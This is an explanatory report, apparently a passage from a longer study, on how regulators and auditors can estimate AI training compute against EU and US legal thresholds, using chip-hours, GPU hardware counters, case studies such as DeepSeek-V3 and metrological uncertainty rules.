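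The two methods are also not fully independent, for the same reason as with Apertus. Model FLOP utilisation is the number of operations the model requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed in the same time. A developer that reports its utilisation has therefore already counted the operations, unless it measured them with the chips' own counters. Nvidia's instructions for measuring utilisation, for example, start from an operation count for the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that count is 2.17 × 10^16 per sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than 6ND and close to a count of the whole attention grid.

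Disclosed utilisation also varies more than the usual assumptions allow. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP from about 250,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, an average of about 20% of their peak. *Thomson* (2026) describes two models that their developer also assessed against the EU thresholds. It uses 85% utilisation for one stage of training and 56% for another, which gives the larger model a total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% would give. The developer had measured utilisation on the smaller model and applied it to the larger one. The 85% figure is surprisingly high, since Epoch AI considered more than 75% very unlikely even on a single chip.

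For a legal threshold, the safe assumption is 100% utilisation, because a lower figure gives a lower total and makes it easier for the developer to stay under the limit. The 30% assumption that *Thomson* calls conservative is therefore lenient for this purpose. At full utilisation, the larger model's chips could have performed at most 7.1 × 10^23 operations in the reported hours, less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A regulator who trusted the hours could tell that the run was under the threshold without knowing the utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold of 10^26 and so would not settle whether the run had passed it.

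### Which method regulators should use

The Frontier Model Forum considers counting operations more precise and often preferable, and suggests the hardware method for a first assessment. Epoch AI also prefers to count operations when it has the information, because utilisation is hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues, however, recommend the hardware method for regulation.

One argument for estimating compute from chip time is that outsiders can check it more easily. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, while only the developer knows the model's architecture and the size of its dataset. Developers guard those details more closely than their chip utilisation. The hardware method also works for unfamiliar training techniques without a new formula for each. For example, AlphaGo Zero's search through possible moves took chip time, which can be counted without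 working out the number of operations per move.

However, chip time does not show what the operations were for. If a law excludes an activity, the developer has to run it on separate chips or find a way to subtract its compute. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques from the definition of training compute. The Commission's guidelines do exclude some activities, such as evaluations, so a developer that runs these activities on its training cluster needs records of which job used which chips.

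Training compute is harder to measure when jobs share chips, because standard utilisation readings do not separate one process from another. If 16-bit training and 8-bit inference run on the same chip, Erben and colleagues would apply the higher 8-bit peak throughput to both and accept an overestimate. They would also let developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip, because complete logs would be unwieldy in a cluster of 100,000 chips, where some hardware fails about every half hour.

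The Forum focuses on precision when all the records are available, while Erben and colleagues focus on what an outsider can check. Utilisation remains the weak point of the hardware method because the figure usually comes from the developer and depends on architectural details that the method is supposed to keep private.

### When the developer publishes little

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, scores the amount of compute, the training time and the hardware as separate items. A developer gets no credit for naming its chips unless it also says how many it used, which the hardware formula requires. Training time only has to be reported to one significant figure, so 20 weeks could mean anything from 15 to 25. That alone could make the compute estimate wrong by up to 25%.

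Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI models, fills many of these gaps using methods described on its *Estimation* page. If a developer does not name its chips, the researchers infer them from the institution and the year, assuming for instance that Google used its own TPU chips of the time. They take missing utilisation figures from comparable models of the same period. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI reported only that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

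For GPT-4, even the chip time comes from second-hand sources. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. They also say that leading training runs usually last two to four months. At 30 to 50% utilisation, those figures give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The whole range is above the EU threshold, but it depends on a chip count OpenAI has not confirmed.

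When there is no usable information about the hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating their scores to their compute. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, checks how reliable the curves are when it leaves some scores out, and adds whatever it knows about the developer's resources.

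Estimating compute from benchmark scores works poorly near the top of a benchmark, where the curve of score against compute flattens. Suppose ten times as much compute raises a score from 50% to 73%. On the same curve, going from 50% to 55% takes 1.6 times as much compute, but going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times as much. A small error in a high score therefore causes a large error in the compute estimate.

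The method also assumes that the undisclosed model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. To estimate compute for leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. A distilled model can score well after relatively little training of its own, in which case the method would overestimate its compute. Threshold laws use compute as a stand-in for capability, so an estimate derived from capability adds no separate evidence. Epoch AI recognises this circularity and advises excluding these estimates from studies of how compute relates to benchmark scores.

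### What the confidence bands mean

Epoch AI labels each entry in its database with one of three confidence levels, each with its own 90% interval. The last two columns show that interval for a central estimate of 10^25 FLOP.

| Label | Factor either way | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

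If the intervals are accurate, about one model in ten falls outside its band. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry. The Speculative band is far wider than the range calculated above because the second-hand reports may also be wrong. MedBERT, a medical language model, is in the Likely group. Its developers reported training for one week on a single V100, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. These missing details could change the total by a factor of four.

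The labels are coarse because each one reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size). A good compute estimate can therefore have a wide uncertainty band when the dataset size is unknown. Figures that developers report directly are labelled Confident because there is little room for a mistake in copying them, but the label does not account for the possibility that the developer's figure is false.

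Models with published records can be used to partly test the narrowest band. The table below shows what an outsider would have estimated from the chip-hours alone, assuming 40% utilisation, which is the middle of Epoch AI's typical range.

| Model | GPU-hours | Developer's total (FLOP) | Estimate at 40% (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 |
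| Apertus 70B | 6 million | 6.74 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.0 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 88,000 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.6 |

All four estimates are within a factor of three of the developer's total. For Beam, whose utilisation averaged 18%, the same assumption would give 2.2 times the true figure, which is also within a factor of three. Only the Llama and Apertus totals come from counting operations, because the developers of EngGPT2 and Thomson used the hardware method themselves. The test also assumes that the chip-hours are correct. For closed models such as GPT-4, the chip-hours are the most doubtful input, and any error in them changes the estimate by the same proportion.

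## How accurately can chips report the work they do?

Estimating compute from chip-hours requires a utilisation rate, which outsiders usually have to guess. Accelerators contain hardware counters that track circuit activity, and engineers already use them to find inefficient jobs. In controlled tests, the right counters give utilisation to within a few percentage points. Converting utilisation into an operation count also requires knowing the number format, which those counters do not record.

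### What "GPU utilisation" measures

Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines the figure that monitoring tools usually label "GPU utilisation" as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel, or program on the chip, was running. It does not count operations. An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors, the units that carry out its arithmetic, and a job that uses only one of them can still show 100% utilisation. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a computing cluster, showed this by running an endless loop on different numbers of multiprocessors. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that the reading can also stay high while a program waits for memory or for other chips.

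Nvidia's *Profiling* guide describes more specific readings. SM activity is the average share of time that the multiprocessors had work assigned to them. It would expose the job that used one multiprocessor in 108, but it counts a multiprocessor as active even when it is waiting for data. Tensor activity is more useful for measuring training compute. It is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units, called Tensor Cores, were active.

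Even tensor activity can overstate utilisation. In a demonstration in Nvidia's guide, an A100 shows about 93% tensor activity while performing 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second, only 81% of its peak of 312 trillion. The peak assumes the chip's clock runs at full speed. A clock at 87% of its maximum would explain the gap, but the guide doesn't give the clock speed.

### Overall FLOP Utilisation

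Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, combine tensor activity with clock speed. They work at Nvidia and call the result Overall FLOP Utilisation, or OFU:

OFU = share of cycles with matrix units active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The formula follows from how a chip's peak is calculated. An H100 has 132 multiprocessors, and the matrix units in each can perform 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. These units run at up to 1,830 MHz, or 1.83 billion cycles per second. The product of these three numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the peak on Nvidia's datasheet. If the matrix units are active in half of the cycles, the chip does half as many operations. If the clock also slows to 1,464 MHz, 80% of its maximum, OFU is 50% × 80% = 40%, and the chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

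Multiplying by clock speed also corrects for idle time. Chips slow their clocks when idle, so idle periods contain fewer cycles. Suppose a chip spends half of each minute working at 1,800 MHz and half idling at 345 MHz. Its matrix units could be active in 84% of the cycles even though they worked only half the time. Multiplying 84% by the average clock speed and dividing by the maximum gives the correct figure, 49%.

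This effect can be large. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from a newer Nvidia monitoring interface with those of a detailed profiler on a range of scientific applications and benchmarks. Two of the readings were off by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points. Correcting for clock speed cut these differences to about 2 and 1 points.

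### Where the reading goes wrong

Matrix units work on fixed-size blocks called tiles. When a matrix does not divide evenly into tiles, the software fills the gap with zeros, and the chip multiplies the zeros too. With 128-by-128 tiles, a 1,000-by-1,000 result matrix grows to 1,024 by 1,024 and takes about 5% more operations. The counters include this extra work, so padding always makes the reading too high.

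Pedersen and colleagues measured the padding on H100s and on GB200s, a newer Nvidia chip. For square matrices at least 4,096 numbers wide, with widths in multiples of 128, padding added 2 to 3% on average and about 9% at most. Even multiples of 128 need some padding, because the software can process tiles in groups and may add whole tiles to complete a group. For other widths above 4,096, the average was about 5% and the maximum about 12%. Padding can add more than 50% to matrices narrower than 512, but large models rarely use them.

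Clock speed introduces a different error, because the tensor counter averages over the whole interval between readings, while the clock reading captures a single instant. During one long multiplication on an H100, the clock varied between 1,201 and 1,558 MHz around a mean of 1,352 MHz, so a single reading could have been up to 11% too low or 15% too high. These errors cancel out over many readings and are negligible for a training run that lasts weeks. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, reading the counters every 30 seconds instead of every second added an uncertainty of at most 0.22 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

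Using the wrong maximum clock speed causes an error that taking more readings doesn't average out. The H100's general maximum is 1,980 MHz, but its matrix units reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats used for training. Dividing by 1,980 instead of 1,830 before multiplying by the datasheet peak gives a total that is 7.6% too low. Nvidia has not published a separate figure for the GB200's matrix units. Pedersen and colleagues use the chip's general maximum of 2,062 MHz, which reproduces the published peak.

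The tensor counter also misses arithmetic done outside the matrix units. This hardly affects the total, because matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer, the building block of language models. A developer could keep matrix multiplications out of the count by running them on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. But on an H100 those units perform only a sixteenth as many operations per cycle as the matrix units, so a large run would become impractically slow.

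### Tests on known multiplications

Pedersen and colleagues tested OFU on matrix multiplications, whose true utilisation they could calculate. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations, so timing the multiplication gave them the true rate without using the counters. For each combination of chip and format, they ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for five minutes each. They then used a profiler to count the operations the chip actually executed and corrected the OFU reading for padding.

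| Chip | Format | Average error before correction (points) | Average error after correction (points) | Corrected readings within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100 | TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100 | FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200 | FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200 | FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200 | NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 95% |

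TF32 is Nvidia's faster substitute for 32-bit numbers, and NVFP4 is its 4-bit format. The correction removes nearly all the error on the H100. On the GB200, it halves the error for TF32 but makes little difference for the other formats. The corrected GB200 readings remain about one percentage point too low, and the researchers suspect that reading the counters 10,000 times a second slowed the measurement.

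These errors are in percentage points of utilisation, so the percentage error in a compute total is larger. An error of two points changes the total by 5% for a run at 40% utilisation and by 10% for a run at 20%. The correction requires the size of every matrix in the job and a separate profiling run, so an auditor with only the routine readings would have to use the uncorrected figure.

### 608 training jobs

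Real training mixes multiplications of many sizes with communication, waiting and restarts. Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the utilisation that the training software reported for 608 jobs. An internal research group ran these jobs in August and September 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 H100s for each. The software, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, calculates the number of operations from the model's design and divides it by the time taken.

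The two averages were almost identical, at 25.1% for the software and 25.0% for the counters, but the figures for individual jobs often differed. The mean absolute difference was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average utilisation. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

Agreement was better for the large jobs that matter most for compute thresholds. For jobs on at least 768 chips, the average difference in each size group was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, or about 2 to 12% of those jobs' utilisation.

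### The miscounted jobs

One job on 288 chips had a reported utilisation of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in Nvidia's clusters, but the counters measured only 25.58%.

The job trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. In most such models, each expert receives the full list of numbers that represents a token. This model first compressed the list from 2,048 numbers to 512, which made the experts' multiplications much smaller. Megatron-LM's formula counted operations as if each expert still received all 2,048 numbers, so its total was about three times too high. With the correct formula, the job's utilisation was 18.45%.

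The same software also miscounted a group of hybrid models, which combine several kinds of layer, because it treated every layer as having the same standard design. For one job, it reported 24.51% when the counters showed 15.56%. After engineers updated the formula to handle each type of layer separately, the software reported about 18% for later runs of a similar model, within a percentage point of the counters.

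The two mistakes affected 82 of the 608 jobs. Without those jobs, the correlation rises from 0.53 to 0.78. But about one in six of the remaining jobs still differed by more than 10 points, and jobs on 16 chips differed by 12 points on average. Even the corrected figure for the 288-chip job is seven points below the counter reading. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from faulty formulas, but they showed this only for the jobs they investigated.

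These figures came from widely used software made by the chips' designer, and nobody had a reason to falsify them. A developer that used the same formula for a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP could in good faith declare 1.2 × 10^25 and notify the European Commission unnecessarily. A formula that left out part of a model would undercount, and could make a run above the threshold appear to be below it. Comparing the operation count with chip-hours will not expose such mistakes if, as with Apertus, the utilisation figure is calculated from the same count. The counters can expose them because they do not depend on a description of the model.

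Counters can also disagree with a formula that is correct for legal purposes. For an image and video model trained on 256 GB200s, the formula gave 26% utilisation, while the counters gave an OFU of 34%, mainly because the formula left out recomputed activations. When Pedersen and colleagues included them, the formula's figure rose to 33%. The Commission's rule excludes recomputation, so the original 26% is closer to what EU law requires. An auditor who relied on the counters would overstate this model's compute by about 30%.

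The readings may also have gaps. Nvidia's monitoring software has to stop collecting them while engineers use certain other profiling tools, and it records blank values until someone restarts it. Anyone with administrator access can pause it, so a verifier would need protection against tampering.

### Number format

The tensor counter counts active cycles the same way for every number format, so an H100 at 40% OFU could be performing about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit or 8 × 10^14 in 8-bit. Some monitoring tools separate tensor activity by format, but the interface that Wassermann and colleagues describe offers only integer, double-precision, half-precision and combined readings, with no category for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

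Many training runs use more than one format, which requires an average of the peaks:

effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak for that format)

If an H100 performs half of its operations in 8-bit arithmetic and half in 16-bit, its effective peak is 1.32 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is lower than the simple average of the two peaks, 1.48 × 10^15 FLOP/s, because the 16-bit half takes twice as long. The developer has to supply the number of operations in each format, so the result still depends partly on the developer's own count, which the counters were meant to avoid.

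Pedersen and colleagues observed how a change of number format affected OFU during 30 days of pre-training on 6,144 GB200s. The run normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit alone while looking for faults. After each switch, the chips did about the same number of operations per second, but OFU rose because the matrix units need more cycles to do the same work in a longer format. An auditor who didn't know about the switches would have concluded that the chips were doing more operations.

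When the mix of formats was known, OFU and the software's figure agreed to within one point on average. Their correlation across the run's 174 jobs was 0.977, much higher than across the 608 jobs.

### The case of DeepSeek-V3

The published figures for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, show how much the choice of number format can matter. DeepSeek (2024) reports 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made to comply with export rules. It has slower links between chips but the same peak 16-bit and 8-bit speeds.

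| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Developer's count per token | 2.5 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip time at 40% of the 16-bit peak | 2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Chip time at 40% of the 8-bit peak | 2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.40 | 7.6 × 10^24 |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives the count per token. This count is higher than 6ND, probably because it includes attention. The paper also gives a training speed of 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the total DeepSeek reported.

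DeepSeek-V3 was trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek ran the large multiplications in the forward and backward passes in FP8, an 8-bit format, and kept attention and a few other sensitive steps in 16-bit or 32-bit formats. Using the 16-bit peak nevertheless gives almost the correct total, while an auditor who knew about the 8-bit training might reasonably choose the 8-bit peak and get twice the correct total.

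The 8-bit estimate is too high because 40% is a typical utilisation for 16-bit training. Zhao and colleagues report 39% or 44% of the 16-bit peak, depending on whether they count half or all of the attention grid. By the lower count, each chip averaged 3.85 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 19% of the 8-bit peak. Using 8-bit numbers speeds up multiplication but does not shorten every delay. Up to 20 of each chip's multiprocessors were handling communication instead of arithmetic, and the chips spent about two seconds of each 20-second training step waiting for work from other chips.

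Allowing for the mix of formats does not solve the problem. If 11% of the operations, roughly the share that 6ND leaves out, were in 16-bit arithmetic, the effective peak would be about 1.78 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the total would still be 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the developer's count.

With counter readings, an auditor would not have had to assume a utilisation rate. OFU would have been about 22% with that mix of formats, ignoring padding and recomputation. From this reading and the chip-hours, the auditor would calculate 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP using the right mix, 2.1 × 10^24 assuming only 16-bit arithmetic, and 4.1 × 10^24 assuming only 8-bit. Erben and colleagues prefer the 8-bit assumption when formats share a chip, and here it would overstate the total by only about a tenth.

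Without counters, an auditor would have to assume 100% utilisation. At that rate, DeepSeek's chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations during pre-training in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the EU threshold of 10^25, but 1.9 × 10^25 in 8-bit. An auditor who trusted the chip-hours could therefore rule out that pre-training had crossed the threshold only by establishing that the developer had not used 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek had used it, so chip-hours alone could not have shown that pre-training stayed below the threshold, even though the actual total was little more than a third of it.

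### Advertised peaks and sparsity

Nvidia also advertises doubled peak rates for matrices with 2:4 sparsity. From each group of four weights, the chip stores the two that are not zero and their positions, selects the matching inputs, and skips the other multiplications. It can then process the matrix in half the time. The advertised rate doubles because it includes the skipped multiplications, but the number the chip performs per second stays the same.

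On sparse matrices, the H100's 16-bit peak rises from 989 to 1,979 trillion operations per second, and its 8-bit peak from 1,979 to 3,958 trillion. A peak of 1,979 trillion can therefore be for either 8-bit arithmetic on ordinary matrices or 16-bit arithmetic on sparse ones. Erben and colleagues tell auditors who use the hardware method to substitute the appropriate peak for sparse training. That has to be the ordinary peak, not the doubled one, because Erben and colleagues leave the zeros out of the count.

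Large models normally train on ordinary matrices, so the doubled figures rarely apply. An auditor who took the highest number on the H100 datasheet and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate Llama 3.1 405B's training compute at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than four times Meta's figure and above the American threshold of 10^26.

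## How large is the uncertainty, and what does it mean near a legal threshold?

If a developer estimates its training compute at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, with an uncertainty of 20%, the true total could well be below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Metrologists have a standard method for calculating such an uncertainty and standard rules for using it to make yes-or-no decisions.

### Calculating an uncertainty

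The method comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. JCGM is a joint committee of eight international standards, science and measurement bodies. The calculation starts with the standard uncertainty of each input, which is the standard deviation of its plausible values. There are two ways to find it.

A Type A evaluation estimates uncertainty statistically from repeated observations. Suppose a developer logs utilisation on each of 60 days, and the readings vary independently with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The standard uncertainty of their average is then 4 ÷ √60, or about half a percentage point.

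A Type B evaluation uses any other evidence, such as a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or an engineer's judgement. Often the evidence gives only an upper and a lower limit. If every value between them is equally likely, the distribution is called rectangular, and its standard uncertainty is half the distance between the limits, divided by √3. If an engineer knows only that utilisation was between 33% and 47%, the standard uncertainty is 7 ÷ √3, or about four percentage points.

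Type A evaluations are not always more reliable than Type B evaluations. According to JCGM, a standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%. The 60 daily readings also wouldn't reveal a fault they all share, such as the miscounted operations in Nvidia's software.

The next step is to combine the inputs. When the total is a product of independent inputs, as in the hardware method, the relative uncertainties add in quadrature:

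relative uncertainty of total = √(chips² + peak rate² + time² + utilisation²)

Each term on the right is one input's relative standard uncertainty. The combined uncertainty is smaller than the sum of these terms because independent errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

One standard uncertainty either side of an estimate covers only about two-thirds of the plausible values. For legal and safety purposes, laboratories usually multiply the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, k, to get an expanded uncertainty. If the distribution is roughly normal (bell-shaped), the resulting interval has about a 95% probability of containing the true value when k = 2, and about 99% when k = 3. Laboratories should always state k, because readers cannot interpret "plus or minus 20%" without it.

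### A budget for one run

The run in this example is invented, and so are its uncertainties. A developer trains a model on 5,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation:

5,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.18 × 10^6 s × 0.40 = 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty | Relative | Share of combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 | 50 chips | 1% | 1% |
| Peak rate | 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 10 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 1% | 1% |
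| Time | 60 days | 29 hours | 2% | 4% |
| Utilisation | 40% | 4 points | 10% | 94% |
| **Total** | **1.03 × 10^25 FLOP** | **0.11 × 10^25 FLOP** | **10.3%** | **100%** |
| Definitional (stated separately) | 0 to 0.15 × 10^25 FLOP extra | Not a standard deviation | – | – |

With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 20.6%, so the true total probably lies between 0.81 × 10^25 and 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is above the EU threshold, but there is only about a 60% probability that the true total is too.

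Utilisation accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Knowing the other three inputs perfectly would reduce the total uncertainty only from 10.3% to 10.0%. Chip counters that measured utilisation with a standard uncertainty of two percentage points would reduce the total to 5.6%. Even then, the interval of 0.91 to 1.14 × 10^25 would include the threshold.

An outsider might know the chips and the dates but know only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%. A rectangular distribution over that range has a standard uncertainty of 11.5 percentage points, or 29% of the central value. The uncertainties in the other inputs are too small to change this figure.

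This case also shows a limit of the k = 2 rule. Doubling the 29% uncertainty gives an interval of 0.43 to 1.62 × 10^25, which is wider than the 0.51 to 1.54 × 10^25 that utilisation of 20% to 60% allows. The interval includes values the outsider has already ruled out because a rectangular distribution has no tails. Taking the middle 95% of the utilisation range instead gives 0.54 to 1.51 × 10^25.

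The last line of the budget covers disagreement over which operations count. Suppose the developer also ran an activity that took 0.15 × 10^25 operations on other chips, and cannot tell whether the regulator would include it. The total is 1.03 × 10^25 without the activity and 1.18 × 10^25 with it. JCGM recognises an incomplete definition as a source of uncertainty, and the developer could assign the extra operations another rectangular distribution. The estimate would then be 1.10 × 10^25, still with a relative uncertainty of about 10%.

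That single figure would hide how much the probability of being over the threshold depends on the ruling. The probability is about 60% without the activity and about 95% with it, so it is more useful to report both totals.

The uncertainty budget leaves out gross mistakes, which JCGM excludes from the calculation. JCGM also warns that a stated uncertainty depends on the integrity of the people who work it out. The 10.3% applies only if the records are genuine and nobody has made a gross mistake, such as using a formula that triples the operation count.

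### Shared errors and factors of two

Adding uncertainties in quadrature gives the wrong answer when inputs share a source of error. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected end to end, all calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Any error in the standard shifts all ten resistors in the same direction, so the errors add up and the uncertainty for the whole chain is 1 ohm. Quadrature would give 0.32 ohm.

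Most of the errors that matter are common to all the chips in a cluster, so they don't average out. Using the wrong maximum clock speed for an H100, for example, makes the total 7.6% too low however many chips there are. Independent errors would shrink with averaging. If each chip's counter had an independent error of 10%, the average across 5,000 chips would be accurate to about 0.14%.

Linked errors can also cancel. If a developer calculates utilisation from its own operation count, a recorded time that is too long makes the utilisation too low by the same factor, so the product of the two is still correct. Treating the two errors as independent would overstate the total's uncertainty.

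The simple percentages also stop working when uncertainties are large. An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of two could be half or double the true value. Writing this as plus or minus 100% would put the lower limit at zero. Logarithms avoid the problem, because halving and doubling are equal distances on a logarithmic scale. Independent factors then combine in quadrature on that scale. If an outsider's figure for chip-hours is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the utilisation by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor F is given by

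ln F = √((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) = 0.80

This makes F about 2.2, whereas multiplying the two factors would give 3.

### Clearing a model or catching it

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reprints a companion JCGM guide on using uncertain measurements to decide whether something meets a limit. Its publisher, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), coordinates the rules that countries apply to instruments such as shop scales and fuel pumps.

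The most basic rule, called simple acceptance, is to compare the estimate with the threshold and ignore the uncertainty. If the estimate is very close to the threshold, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. A regulator could clear a model that is over the threshold or regulate one that is under it.

A guard band makes one of these mistakes less likely by moving the decision point away from the legal limit. In a normal distribution, there is a 5% chance that the true value is more than 1.64 standard uncertainties above the estimate. To clear a model with 95% confidence, the regulator therefore needs an estimate low enough that adding 1.64 standard uncertainties still leaves it at or below the threshold. With the 10.3% uncertainty of the invented run:

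estimate × (1 + 1.64 × 0.103) = 10^25, so estimate = 0.86 × 10^25

Conversely, the regulator can be 95% confident that a model is over the threshold only if the estimate is above 1.20 × 10^25. Traffic police use this second kind of guard band. In OIML's example, a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above.

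The gap between the two decision points widens quickly as the estimate becomes less precise. The table applies the same 95% test to the EU threshold. The last two rows use Epoch AI's confidence bands, which cover 90% of cases, leaving 5% on each side.

| Quality of the estimate | Clear the model below (FLOP) | Treat it as over the threshold above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Good records and chip counters (5.6%) | 0.92 × 10^25 | 1.10 × 10^25 |
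| Invented run above (10.3%) | 0.86 × 10^25 | 1.20 × 10^25 |
| Outsider, utilisation between 20% and 60% | 0.69 × 10^25 | 1.82 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI "Confident" (factor of 3) | 0.33 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI "Likely" (factor of 10) | 0.1 × 10^25 | 10 × 10^25 |

When an estimate falls between the two figures in a table row, the evidence does not show with 95% confidence whether the run crossed the threshold. The hypothetical run's estimate of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP is in this range even with chip counters.

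Guarding against one mistake makes the other more common. OIML describes a factory in which ten of every 100 components are out of tolerance. Inspection with a narrow guard band lets only one of the ten through, but it also rejects seven good components. Choosing between these risks is a policy decision because it depends on how much harm each mistake does.

There is a case for guarding against wrongful clearance under the EU threshold, because a developer wrongly found to be above it can contest the result, while one wrongly cleared reports nothing. Under a treaty banning large training runs, an accusation of cheating could have serious consequences, so the parties might prefer the traffic-police rule, which guards against wrongful accusations.

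The number of mistakes also depends on how many models are near the threshold. With an uncertainty of 10.3%, a run that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP would almost never produce an estimate below the threshold. A run that took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would produce one about a third of the time. If developers plan their runs to finish just under the threshold, borderline cases will become more common.

### The Commission's 30% margin

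The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the developer's "best judgement", the result is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". It says the margin allows for the difficulty of estimating cumulative compute, for example before training is complete. It also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The word "overall" suggests that the 30% covers all estimation errors combined. The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so a report of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 0.56 and 1.04 × 10^25. A run that used almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported as just under 10^25 and still be within the margin.

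The Commission does not give a confidence level, so "within 30%" could mean several things. The table shows how much the interpretation matters for reported compute of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming a normal distribution except where stated.

| Meaning of "within 30%" | Standard uncertainty | Chance that the true total is above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| True in 99% of cases | 12% | 2% |
| True in about 95% of cases (k = 2) | 15% | 5% |
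| Always true, all values equally likely | 17% | 8% |
| One standard deviation | 30% | 20% |

The developer compares its best estimate directly with the 10^25 threshold, a rule known as simple acceptance. The 30% margin does not move the threshold or create a guard band around it. OIML notes that users of simple acceptance normally also cap the uncertainty, and the margin can be read as such a cap, though a loose one by the standards of legal metrology. In OIML's example, when inspectors check an instrument, the expanded uncertainty of their measurement must be no more than a third of the error the law permits in the instrument.

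If the 30% is a k = 2 figure (two standard uncertainties), the estimate must be about 0.8 × 10^25 or less for 95% confidence that the model is below the 10^25 threshold. Under the Commission's rule, a developer with an estimate between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^25 still does not have to submit a notification.

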